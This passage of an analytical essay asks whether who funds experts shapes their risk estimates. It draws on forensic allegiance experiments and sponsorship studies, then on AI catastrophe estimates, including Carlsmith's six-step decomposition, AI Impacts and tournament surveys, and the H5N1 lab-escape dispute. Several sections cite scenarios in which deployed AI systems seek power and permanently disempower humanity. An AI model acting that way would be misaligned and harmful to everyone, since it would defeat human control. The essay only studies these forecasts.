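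The experiment does not isolate the effect of money. Both groups earned the same, but the lawyer assigned them a side, gave them a one-sided account of the case and hinted at more work, any of which could have changed the scores. A grant to study catastrophic risk often comes with all three, though the funder's wishes are usually less clear than a lawyer's.

### Opposing experts in real cases

Before the experiment, the same research group had found larger gaps in court. According to Short, prosecution experts in the group's 2008 study of 23 Texas trials gave higher PCL-R scores than defence experts (*d* = 1.03). In *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (2009), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues compared three instruments in cases where opposing experts had scored the same person. They measured agreement with a coefficient on which 1 is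 perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Instrument | Agreement between opposing experts |
|---|---|
| Static-99 (an earlier version of the Static-99R) | 0.64 |
| Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool-Revised | 0.48 |
| PCL-R | 0.42 |

The differences often favoured the side that had hired the expert, and allegiance seemed to affect the Static-99 less than the others. This ranking matches the experiment. But in real cases lawyers also look for experts who already agree with them, and the experts may choose their side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, found that the forensic psychologists who would accept death-penalty cases from the defence but not the prosecution were those who most opposed the death penalty.

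The difference between the experiment's *d* of up to 0.85 and the field study's 1.03 can't be attributed to selection alone, because the real experts also spent weeks or months with the lawyers, interviewed the offenders and looked for different information. Murrie and colleagues thought their 15-minute meeting influenced experts less than most real cases do. We can conclude only that influence alone can produce a gap of the same order as the one in court.

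When opposing experts disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, and both might be. In *Partisan allegiance in legal cases involving sexual assault*, Adams and Jung (2020) therefore did their own Static-99R scoring of the offenders in Canadian sentencing decisions. Prosecution experts' scores tracked the researchers' but were more often higher than lower. Short adds that there were too few defence experts to establish whether they erred the other way. The researchers' scores are an imperfect standard because they worked only from the written decisions, but catastrophe estimates have no comparable standard.

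### Each side's favourite reference class

The Static-99R holds up better than the PCL-R when experts score it, but the score alone doesn't show how likely a man is to reoffend. To estimate that, the expert has to look up how often earlier offenders with the same score reoffended, and the instrument's developers provide four comparison groups with different reoffending rates. They tell assessors to choose the group that most closely matches the offender, and acknowledge that this takes professional judgment. The expert is choosing a reference class, a choice that also matters in forecasts of catastrophe.

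In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) asked 109 evaluators how they choose and report these rates. Evaluators who mostly worked for the defence preferred the routine-offender group and five-year reoffending rates, while those who mostly worked for the prosecution preferred the high-risk group and ten-year rates. Defence evaluators were also more inclined to report confidence intervals and the instrument's error rate, which make the risk look less certain.

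Suppose, using invented figures, that 8% of routine offenders with a certain score reoffend within five years, while 24% of high-risk offenders with that score reoffend within ten. Two experts who agree on all ten items can then tell the court 8% and 24% without either making an arithmetic error. Careful measurement has only moved their disagreement to a later step, the choice of offender group and time period, where the instrument no longer constrains them.

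Because this was a survey, it can't separate influence from selection. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* quotes the researchers as saying that selection, allegiance or both play some role. They accept that reasonable professionals can disagree about the best comparison group, and worry mainly that opinions divide so neatly between prosecution and defence. Evaluators employed by state agencies tended to fall between the two sides, though closer to the prosecution, and were the most likely to say they found it difficult to choose a comparison group.

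The choice of comparison group has a larger effect on catastrophe estimates because forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no manual and no set list of groups to choose from. A forensic expert can at least compare an offender with the men in a sample. No similar comparison can settle whether advanced AI resembles earlier technologies or the arrival of a more capable species.

### When the experts did not lean

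McAuliff and Arter (2016) provide the most important counter-evidence. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl who had allegedly been abused. Suggestibility here means how far an interviewer's questions can shape what a child reports. They randomly varied who had hired the expert and whether the interview was low in suggestibility or full of leading questions and similar faults.

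The experts described what they would emphasise in court. Those hired by the prosecution emphasised more points that favoured the prosecution than those hired by the defence did, but only when the interview was low in suggestibility. According to Short, the gap had a *d* of 0.84, almost as large as the largest PCL-R gap. When the interview was clearly flawed, experts on both sides focused on its flaws. The title of Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, states the opposite of what the study found.

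Allegiance also did not significantly change how the experts rated the girl's accuracy or the quality of the interview, though it did change what they chose to talk about. They rated the flawed interview lower whichever side had hired them. A catastrophe estimate is more like a rating than a list of talking points, so this is evidence against the claim that a sponsor can easily shift a stated probability.

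McAuliff and Arter suggest that allegiance should be common, because most evidence in real cases is neither excellent nor terrible. That is a guess, since their experiment tested only a fairly good interview and a bad one. The implications for catastrophe estimates are mixed. If strong evidence stops experts from favoring the side that hired them, estimates with little evidence behind them are vulnerable to a sponsor's influence. But the experts who favored their side in this experiment had good evidence, and their ratings still did not shift in that side's favor.

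### Later replications

Later experiments have mostly asked students or psychologists to judge whether a child's allegation of abuse is believable. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions* (Sauerland and colleagues, 2020) reports three such experiments, with 143, 139 and 123 students. Each student received a case file with a letter from the defence or the prosecution that emphasised the parts of the file favourable to that side. In all three experiments, students hired by the defence found the allegation less reliable than those hired by the prosecution did, with a *d* of about 0.47.

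*The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (Arbiyah and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments with the same case file. In the second, 205 students each received a letter from one side, a letter from the other, or no letter, and the letters had no detectable effect. The materials were almost the same, so this is a failure to replicate.

The most recent test falls between the two. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess credibility. They told each participant that the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court had hired them, then asked them to rate the credibility of an ambiguous allegation from 0 to 100. Combining the published groups gives average ratings of about 20 among those assigned to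 the defence, 27 among those assigned to the victim's lawyer and 28 among those assigned to the court. The differences fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060).

A real but moderate effect often produces such a result in a small study. Otzipka and Volbert planned for 206 participants but had to settle for fewer. Their averages and standard deviations give a *d* of about 0.4 for the gap between the opposing sides, close to what Sauerland and colleagues found. The sides did differ significantly, if only just (*p* = 0.047), in their choice of evidence. Participants hired by the defence gave more weight to points against the allegation than those hired by the victim's lawyer. This resembles McAuliff and Arter's finding that allegiance affects emphasis more reliably than ratings.

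| Study | What people judged | Gap between opposing sides (*d*) | Chance that the expert for the prosecution or victim gives the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | Psychopathy, on the PCL-R | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Murrie and colleagues | Risk of reoffending, on the Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Reliability of a child's allegation | 0.47 | 63% |
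| Otzipka and Volbert | Credibility of a child's allegation | about 0.4, not significant | 61% |

The last column assumes bell curves with equal spread. If the claim is right, the two studies of children's allegations should show the largest gaps, because their participants had no scoring sheet. In fact, their gaps are smaller than those on the PCL-R. The comparison is loose, since practising experts who meet a lawyer in person may respond more strongly than students who read a letter. Still, the evidence for the claim comes mainly from one good experiment with two instruments, and experiments with other materials don't extend the pattern to even more subjective judgments.

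Attempts to remove allegiance have mostly failed. Sauerland and colleagues told participants to consider arguments on both sides, and later gave them three alternative scenarios, but neither worked. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants score every piece of evidence against three competing explanations, a method intelligence analysts use, but this made no significant difference. In an experiment with 38 participants, Short told one of two groups about an expert witness's duty to be impartial. That didn't help either, though an experiment that small could easily miss a modest improvement.

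### Between a trial and an opinion

Court experts judge one person at a time. Two other kinds of estimate look more like forecasts of catastrophe, because they combine some data with many assumptions about the future.

A cost-effectiveness model estimates what a health system pays for each extra year of healthy life from a treatment. Trials usually end after months or a few years, so the modeller has to assume how long the benefit will last and what patients' care will cost in later decades. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, compared more than 8,000 such analyses, nearly 30% of which had industry sponsors. The sponsored analyses had about twice the odds of finding a cost below $50,000 per healthy year and more than three times the odds of finding one below $150,000. Among treatments that worked better but cost more, the sponsored analyses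 estimated the cost of a healthy year to be about a third lower.

This is a clear funding effect in a field where results depend heavily on assumptions. It doesn't show that assumptions are easier to influence than trials, because the odds ratios are no larger than the ratio of about 4 that Lexchin and colleagues found for drug research. The outcomes also differ, so the comparison is rough. Companies may pay for models mainly when they expect their drug to look like good value, which would produce part of the gap without any biased assumptions.

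*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which American and European experts estimated the cost of nuclear power in 2030. Experts who worked in the nuclear industry expected costs about 32% higher than academics did, and those in the public sector about 14% higher. The industry result is unexpected, because an employer that sells reactors would presumably want people to think they will be cheap.

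Perhaps people in the industry know more about how nuclear projects run over budget, or perhaps high expected costs suit the industry because they strengthen the case for subsidies and research money. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from the estimates which is right. An AI company's estimate of the risk from its own technology is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a high number can come from inside knowledge, candour or an interest that outsiders haven't thought of. These elicitations do at least show that experts with little data don't automatically give the answer that seems to suit their employer.

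### Which of the sponsor's channels remain

A drug company can influence a study through its question, comparator, design, analysis, publication and wording. Some of these channels apply almost unchanged to a stated probability, while others have no real equivalent.

Sponsors can choose the question in catastrophic risk estimation as fully as they can in biomedical and policy research. Whoever commissions an estimate decides whether it covers only extinction or also the permanent loss of human control, and whether the period is ten years or a century. A longer period can raise the probability but not lower it, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within a century. The same is true of a broader definition. A funder could therefore get a higher or lower number from the same honest expert by asking a different question.

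The reference class in a forecast works like the comparator in a drug trial, because it sets the baseline from which forecasters adjust. The survey of evaluators suggests that bias is likely to enter through the choice of reference class, even if the funder doesn't ask for it. Researchers who work together for years may come to share a baseline without noticing that they chose it.

Asking experts to estimate catastrophic risk involves few of the design and conduct choices in a clinical trial, because there are no patients to enrol, blind or monitor and no trial to stop early. The organiser still chooses who sits on the panel and what they read beforehand. In the experiments with students, everyone received the same case file and only the covering letter differed. Sending experts a background paper before asking for their probabilities is similar. An organiser could test whether the paper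 affects their answers by sending different papers to two randomly chosen halves of the panel.

The scope for influencing results through analysis carries over well from drug research to estimates of catastrophic risk. Drug researchers can choose among outcomes and statistical methods, and people who collect probability estimates can choose how to combine them. The mean of the probabilities given by the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report was about six times the median. An organisation could publish either figure as "the experts' estimate" without changing any reviewer's answer.

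Publication bias also affects estimates of catastrophic risk, where it is harder to detect. An unpublished trial leaves behind patients, contracts and perhaps a registry entry, but someone who privately thinks the risk is negligible and never says so leaves no trace. However, sponsors have less control over these estimates than over trials, whose data they own. An expert who loses a grant can still publish an estimate online.

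The conclusion of a risk estimate is the number itself, so its wording is mostly inseparable from the result. A sponsor can still influence how the figure is described, for example by calling 5% "one in twenty" or "unlikely".

A sponsor can also influence a stated probability in a way that isn't possible in an honest trial. A researcher who finds that 47% of patients responded and reports 52% has committed fraud. But if an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, talks to colleagues at a new job and decides that it is 8%, nobody has done anything wrong, and the colleagues may have had good arguments. Outsiders can't tell influence from learning, so the usual defences against misconduct would not detect the influence.

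### Six small leans

Many catastrophe estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps, so a small bias in the same direction at every step compounds. For example, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5% multiplies six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show the result if every probability rises or falls by a tenth of its value, with a cap at 100%.

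| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Each a tenth higher | Each a tenth lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 88% | 72% |
| AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still seems worth deploying | 40% | 44% | 36% |
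| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 44% | 36% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 85.5% |
| **All six steps** | **5.1%** | **8.7%** | **2.7%** |

Few people could say with confidence that 40% is right and 44% is wrong, yet the final estimates differ by a factor of more than three. Raising the probability of each of the first five steps by only about 14%, and the last to 100%, would double the original estimate.

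These calculations assume that the errors at every step go in the same direction. If each step were equally likely to be a tenth too high or a tenth too low, the errors would partly cancel, and the result would typically be off by about a quarter. A shared motive therefore matters more than ordinary carelessness, because a person who wants the danger to be large, or small, wants the same thing at every step.

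The forensic experiment suggests that a lean of a tenth is a fairly strong assumption. The gap between the sides was three points, which is roughly 9% to 25% of individual scores that ran from about 12 to 35. A step raised by a tenth is 22% higher than one lowered by a tenth, which is near the top of that range. Also, nobody has shown that people who estimate AI risk respond to a foundation or an AI company as forensic psychologists respond to a lawyer.

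If sponsors did influence estimates of catastrophic risk, the effect would be hard to see in any one estimate. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed so widely that a shift from 5.1% to 8.7% would not stand out. Detecting the influence would require comparing many estimators grouped by who pays them, or the same people's estimates before and after they changed employers.

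## Whether published estimates differ by who pays

Nobody seems to have sorted catastrophe estimates by who pays the people who make them, as Davidson and many others did with drug trials. The closest study is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("p(doom)" is slang for a catastrophe estimate, usually about AI). Field tested AI experts' familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety but collected no personal information, so nobody can match the answers with employers. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), he found that part of the experts' disagreement came from how much of the safety debate they had encountered. They also fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

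If exposure to the arguments raises people's estimates, a grant to read about AI safety for a year could raise the recipient's estimates without any pressure from the funder. To test this, researchers would have to record who funds the survey respondents. For now, the best substitute is to compare surveys of groups with different sources of funding.

### Five sets of answers about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities, debated them in teams for months and revised them. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

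AI Impacts, a research organisation whose surveys Katja Grace leads, polls a much larger and less specialised group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

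The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

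In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 attendees who let the organisers share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Company leaders have not all answered the same question. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews.

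| Group | What they estimated | By when | Answers | Who paid | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 89 in the tournament | Donors other than Open Philanthropy | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | Some of the tournament's 80 experts | The same | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline in the main version | 1,489 across three versions | AI Impacts, partly funded by Open Philanthropy | 10% |
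| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Not published with the summary | The institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee since 2022 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Leaders in existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 | The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the summit | 25% |
| Company leaders | Whatever the interviewer asked | Usually none | 3 | Their own companies | About 10–25% (range) |

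The estimates rise roughly with how closely people's work is tied to the danger, as they would if funding pushed estimates up. But they also rise as the questions become broader. A future in which everybody survives under the permanent control of machines counts as a catastrophe in the AI Impacts and summit questions, but not in the tournament's or the panel's. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so its 25% includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Several attendees said they thought extinction much less likely than disempowerment, and one put extinction below 10%.

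The word "catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds next to the panel's answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance.

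### People who choose to answer

The tournament is the cleanest of these comparisons, because superforecasters and experts answered the same question, and the experts' median was eight times as high. Many of the experts earn their living working on the risks they were judging, while the superforecasters don't. But the experts also know more about AI, and about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters have built their records on questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right, which could lead them to underrate an unprecedented danger. The tournament therefore can't separate the effect of money from the effects of expertise, prior belief or the decision to join.

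Self-selection can produce a large gap by itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event, before it began, almost the same question as AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was between 40% and 60%, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey. People can give such high estimates without depending on AI safety grants. The Harvard question added the condition that AI development goes unimpeded, and the audience answered more than two years later, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

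Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group of volunteers, who forecast how fast AI would improve. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but usually five years or less.

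Selection could also explain the summit's median. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 26% of researchers gave a probability of 25% or more. At the summit, about half did. If the summit had drawn its attendees from those researchers, people at 25% or above would only have had to be about 2.8 times as likely to end up in the room as the others:

(50 / 50) / (26 / 74) = 2.8

A preference that strong is plausible at a meeting about existential risk, and the organisers acknowledged that their respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. The calculation doesn't account for the differences between the two questions. It shows that the summit's median could be high even if nobody raised their estimate for money, though some may have.

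### One funder, several answers

Open Philanthropy has supported AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and their surveys have produced medians of 2%, 10% and 25%. The estimates in the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned of Carlsmith's report were even further apart. This spread does not suggest that the funder steered estimates toward a particular number.

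This is good evidence against crude pressure on the results, but weaker evidence against a general upward push, because all three numbers could be higher than they would have been with other funders. No organisation independent of this network of donors has run a comparable survey that could serve as a baseline. The prediction website Metaculus comes closest, since anyone can forecast there. In March 2026 its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. That AI figure is close to the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts and about eight times the superforecasters' figure. But Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and many presumably use the site because they already follow the debate about AI.

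Two older surveys show how far answers can differ even within the AI safety field. In 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked people at several organisations for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median of the 44 answers was 30%. At about the same time, another team asked 75 people from an overlapping list of organisations about an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. The median was 10%, although the broader question should have produced a higher number.

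The two teams compared their surveys and found some likely reasons for the difference. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in the first survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the second. The second survey also offered a fixed list of answers, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led respondents to think low answers were normal. A survey's designers can shift the median this way without meaning to.

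### Sorting by employer

The first of those surveys also published answers by employer. The median was 70% among MIRI's staff, 26% among OpenAI's, and 26% among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI's staff. So the median at OpenAI, an AI company, matched that of the wider group, and the outlier was MIRI, a non-profit.

There is no sign in the data that the company's staff gave lower answers than people at non-profits, as they might have if their employer's interests had influenced them. But the groups are too small to separate the effects of employer, belief and self-selection. MIRI had only five respondents, and it probably attracts people who share the views of its co-founder Yudkowsky, which are among the most pessimistic in the field. The company staff who answered research the long-term effects of AI, and may differ a lot from their colleagues.

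AI Impacts made a larger comparison in its 2023 survey, and its *FAQ* reports that industry and academic researchers both had medians of at least 5%. This is the most direct evidence on employers from a broad sample, and it suggests that a company salary doesn't make much difference. The medians could still hide a moderate difference, because people tend to give round numbers, and two groups whose views differ somewhat can share a median of 5%. "Industry" also covers every company whose staff publish. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most powerful systems, because those companies publish less than they used to.

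### The objection to AI Impacts' funding

The best-known complaint that money has affected an estimate of catastrophic risk concerns these surveys. In the 2023 round, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* later pointed out that Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds had helped pay for AI Impacts, and reported that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement had influenced how the survey framed its questions.

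Most of the specific criticisms were about that framing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the invitation after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and said that almost any answers to them could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

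Grace replied that researchers' views on extinction deserve at least one survey, that her colleagues disagree about the danger, and that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against it. The last point is fair, and that piece, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", was an entry for the Future Fund's prize.

Grace writes in the *FAQ* that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the group has little incentive to please funders. She adds that much of the money went to respondents, at about $50 each, to persuade people with no interest in the subject to take part, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it deliberately. The payments are a good argument. The ease of fundraising is a weaker one, since money may come easily because the donors already like the project. That would be selection, which requires no dishonesty on Grace's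 part.

Her evidence about the respondents is stronger than either argument. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole group. In 2022 she also sent invitations under the names and logos of different organisations, including MIRI, and the logos made no systematic difference to response rates.

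Most of the invited researchers still never replied. It is possible to calculate how different they would have to be to change the picture. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the latest survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of respondents were at 1% or below. Suppose that the true median among all the invited researchers is 1%. Then half of them are at 1% or below, but they supplied only a quarter of the answers, and their response rate relative to that of the others must have been:

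(25 / 50) / (75 / 50) = 1/3

The sceptics would have to have been only a third as likely to answer. Differences that large between groups of researchers would be surprising. In 2023 women responded at about 66% of the usual rate, and people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia at 84%. Those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than average, so their lower response rate reduced the result.

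The framing of the questions is harder to defend. AI Impacts varies its wording, and one version specifies a loss of human control while another sets a limit of 100 years. In 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%. But the same team wrote all the versions, and they all mention extinction. According to Portfolio, when a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, but they give a newspaper reader very different impressions of the profession.

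The *FAQ* also discusses a much larger effect. Karger and colleagues gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that the finding applies to her survey, because somebody who thought the chance was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that people who answer 5% don't mean one in a million. But if the result is even partly real, a funder's choice between two reasonable question formats could change the answer far more than any funding effect found in drug trials.

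The evidence gives no reason to think that AI Impacts' donors determined researchers' answers, but it can't rule out that they preferred to fund a survey about extinction over one about what worries people most. The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and December 2024, although the main questions stayed almost the same. Events in AI explain that rise more plausibly than a sudden change in donors' influence.

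### Company leaders and their staff

Company leaders do not obviously give lower estimates than researchers with less to lose, although the tobacco comparison predicts that they would play down the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei at 10–25%, Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, at 10–20%, and the academic Yoshua Bengio at 20%. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

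The figures in such lists come from interviews and posts that use different definitions and deadlines, and people who think the chance is negligible have less reason to announce a number. Other prominent people in the industry disagree with Amodei. Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Meta was then the main American company releasing powerful open models, so commercial interests could explain his view, but so could his long-standing scientific opinion that systems like today's chatbots won't lead to human-level intelligence.

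Estimates from people lower in the hierarchy are at least as high. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss.

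Nanda and Irving gave their views in interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, reports that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree to be interviewed, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews. When the conversation turned to marketing, one interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her.

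A safety researcher at an AI company has conflicting interests. The company presumably wants the public to feel safe, but a safety team matters more if the danger is large. High estimates from these researchers don't refute the idea that company money lowers estimates, because most of the sample are employees whose jobs depend on the risk.

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers have since worked for AI companies, which allows a crude before-and-after comparison. In 2021 Nanda gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He now works at Google DeepMind and says at least 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65% in 2021, later worked at OpenAI, resigned, and told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he put the chance of disaster at 70%. Neither seems to have become less worried after working for an AI company. But two people are weak evidence, the questions were not the same, and several years of rapid progress in AI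 could have raised estimates that a company salary would otherwise have lowered.

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags people who lead or co-founded companies that build the most advanced AI as having a conflict of interest, and adds that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. The flag is reasonable but one-sided, since it marks Amodei but would not mark the head of an institute whose grants depend on the risk being large. It also doesn't account well for people who change jobs. Karnofsky, whom *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists at 50%, spent years giving away money at Open Philanthropy and then joined Anthropic.

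### A laboratory escape, estimated twice

The clearest dispute between people with opposite stakes is about pandemics. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Supporters hoped such work would help predict pandemics, while critics feared it would start one.

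Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security in Baltimore, called for a moratorium in the journal *mBio* in 2014. They multiplied two probabilities. American records showed 4 infections among staff in fewer than 2,044 years of work at high-containment laboratories, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of flu epidemics suggested that one infected worker would start a worldwide spread between 5% and 60% of the time. The product is:

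0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

They therefore put the risk of a pandemic at roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does this work. Separate records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases showed about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, which gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year.

Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015 that these rates did not describe his laboratory. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, and his staff worked with extra protections, including vaccination against H5N1. He reduced the probability for each of these safeguards and estimated that an escape would occur less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was at least three million times higher.

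| Assumption | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | High-containment laboratories in general | His own laboratory |
| Infections among staff | 0.2% per laboratory per year | Far lower, because of extra protections |
| An infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | Very unlikely, because staff have vaccines and treatment |
| Result | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year | Less than once in 33 billion years |

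Most of the gap comes from the reference class and from how the safeguards combine. If six safeguards each cut the risk tenfold and fail independently, they cut it a millionfold. Real safeguards can fail together, for instance when a laboratory is badly run or a worker hides a mistake. If that happens in only one infection in 1,000, the risk is at least 0.2% × 0.1% × 5%, or one in 10 million per year, which is about 3,300 times Fouchier's figure. His objection to the general rate was reasonable, but nobody has the data to support a number as small as one in 33 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range also had a weakness, because it assumed that the new virus would spread between people as it had between ferrets.

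Both sides had a stake in the dispute. A moratorium would have stopped Fouchier's research, and his reputation depended on its being safe. Lipsitch was a prominent campaigner against such experiments, and he and Inglesby argued for spending the money on safer kinds of research, some of it closer to Lipsitch's own. The funder doesn't explain the disagreement, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had supported both Fouchier's flu research and Lipsitch's epidemiology. Open Philanthropy's large grants to Inglesby's centre began in 2017, after the dispute. Each side's estimates matched what it wanted to happen to the research, but they also matched what it believed and knew best. Fouchier knew his own laboratory, while his critics knew how epidemics spread, so the dispute can't show how much of the difference came from stake rather than expertise or belief.

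In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this research, and the NIH commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In its final report, published in 2016, Gryphon found the data on human error and laboratory infections too poor for reliable absolute probabilities, so it mainly compared the altered viruses with natural ones. It concluded that some of the experiments would raise the risk and others would not. The government ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review process.

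The NIH was not a neutral client. It had funded the research in question, and its director and the head of its infectious disease institute had defended that research in the *Washington Post* in 2011. Gryphon still declined to give an overall probability, though a reassuring one would have suited the NIH best. This is slight evidence against the idea that funders get the answers they want, although a funder would also find a report with no overall probability easier to accept than one giving a figure of 0.1% per year.

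### Newer estimates of pandemic risk

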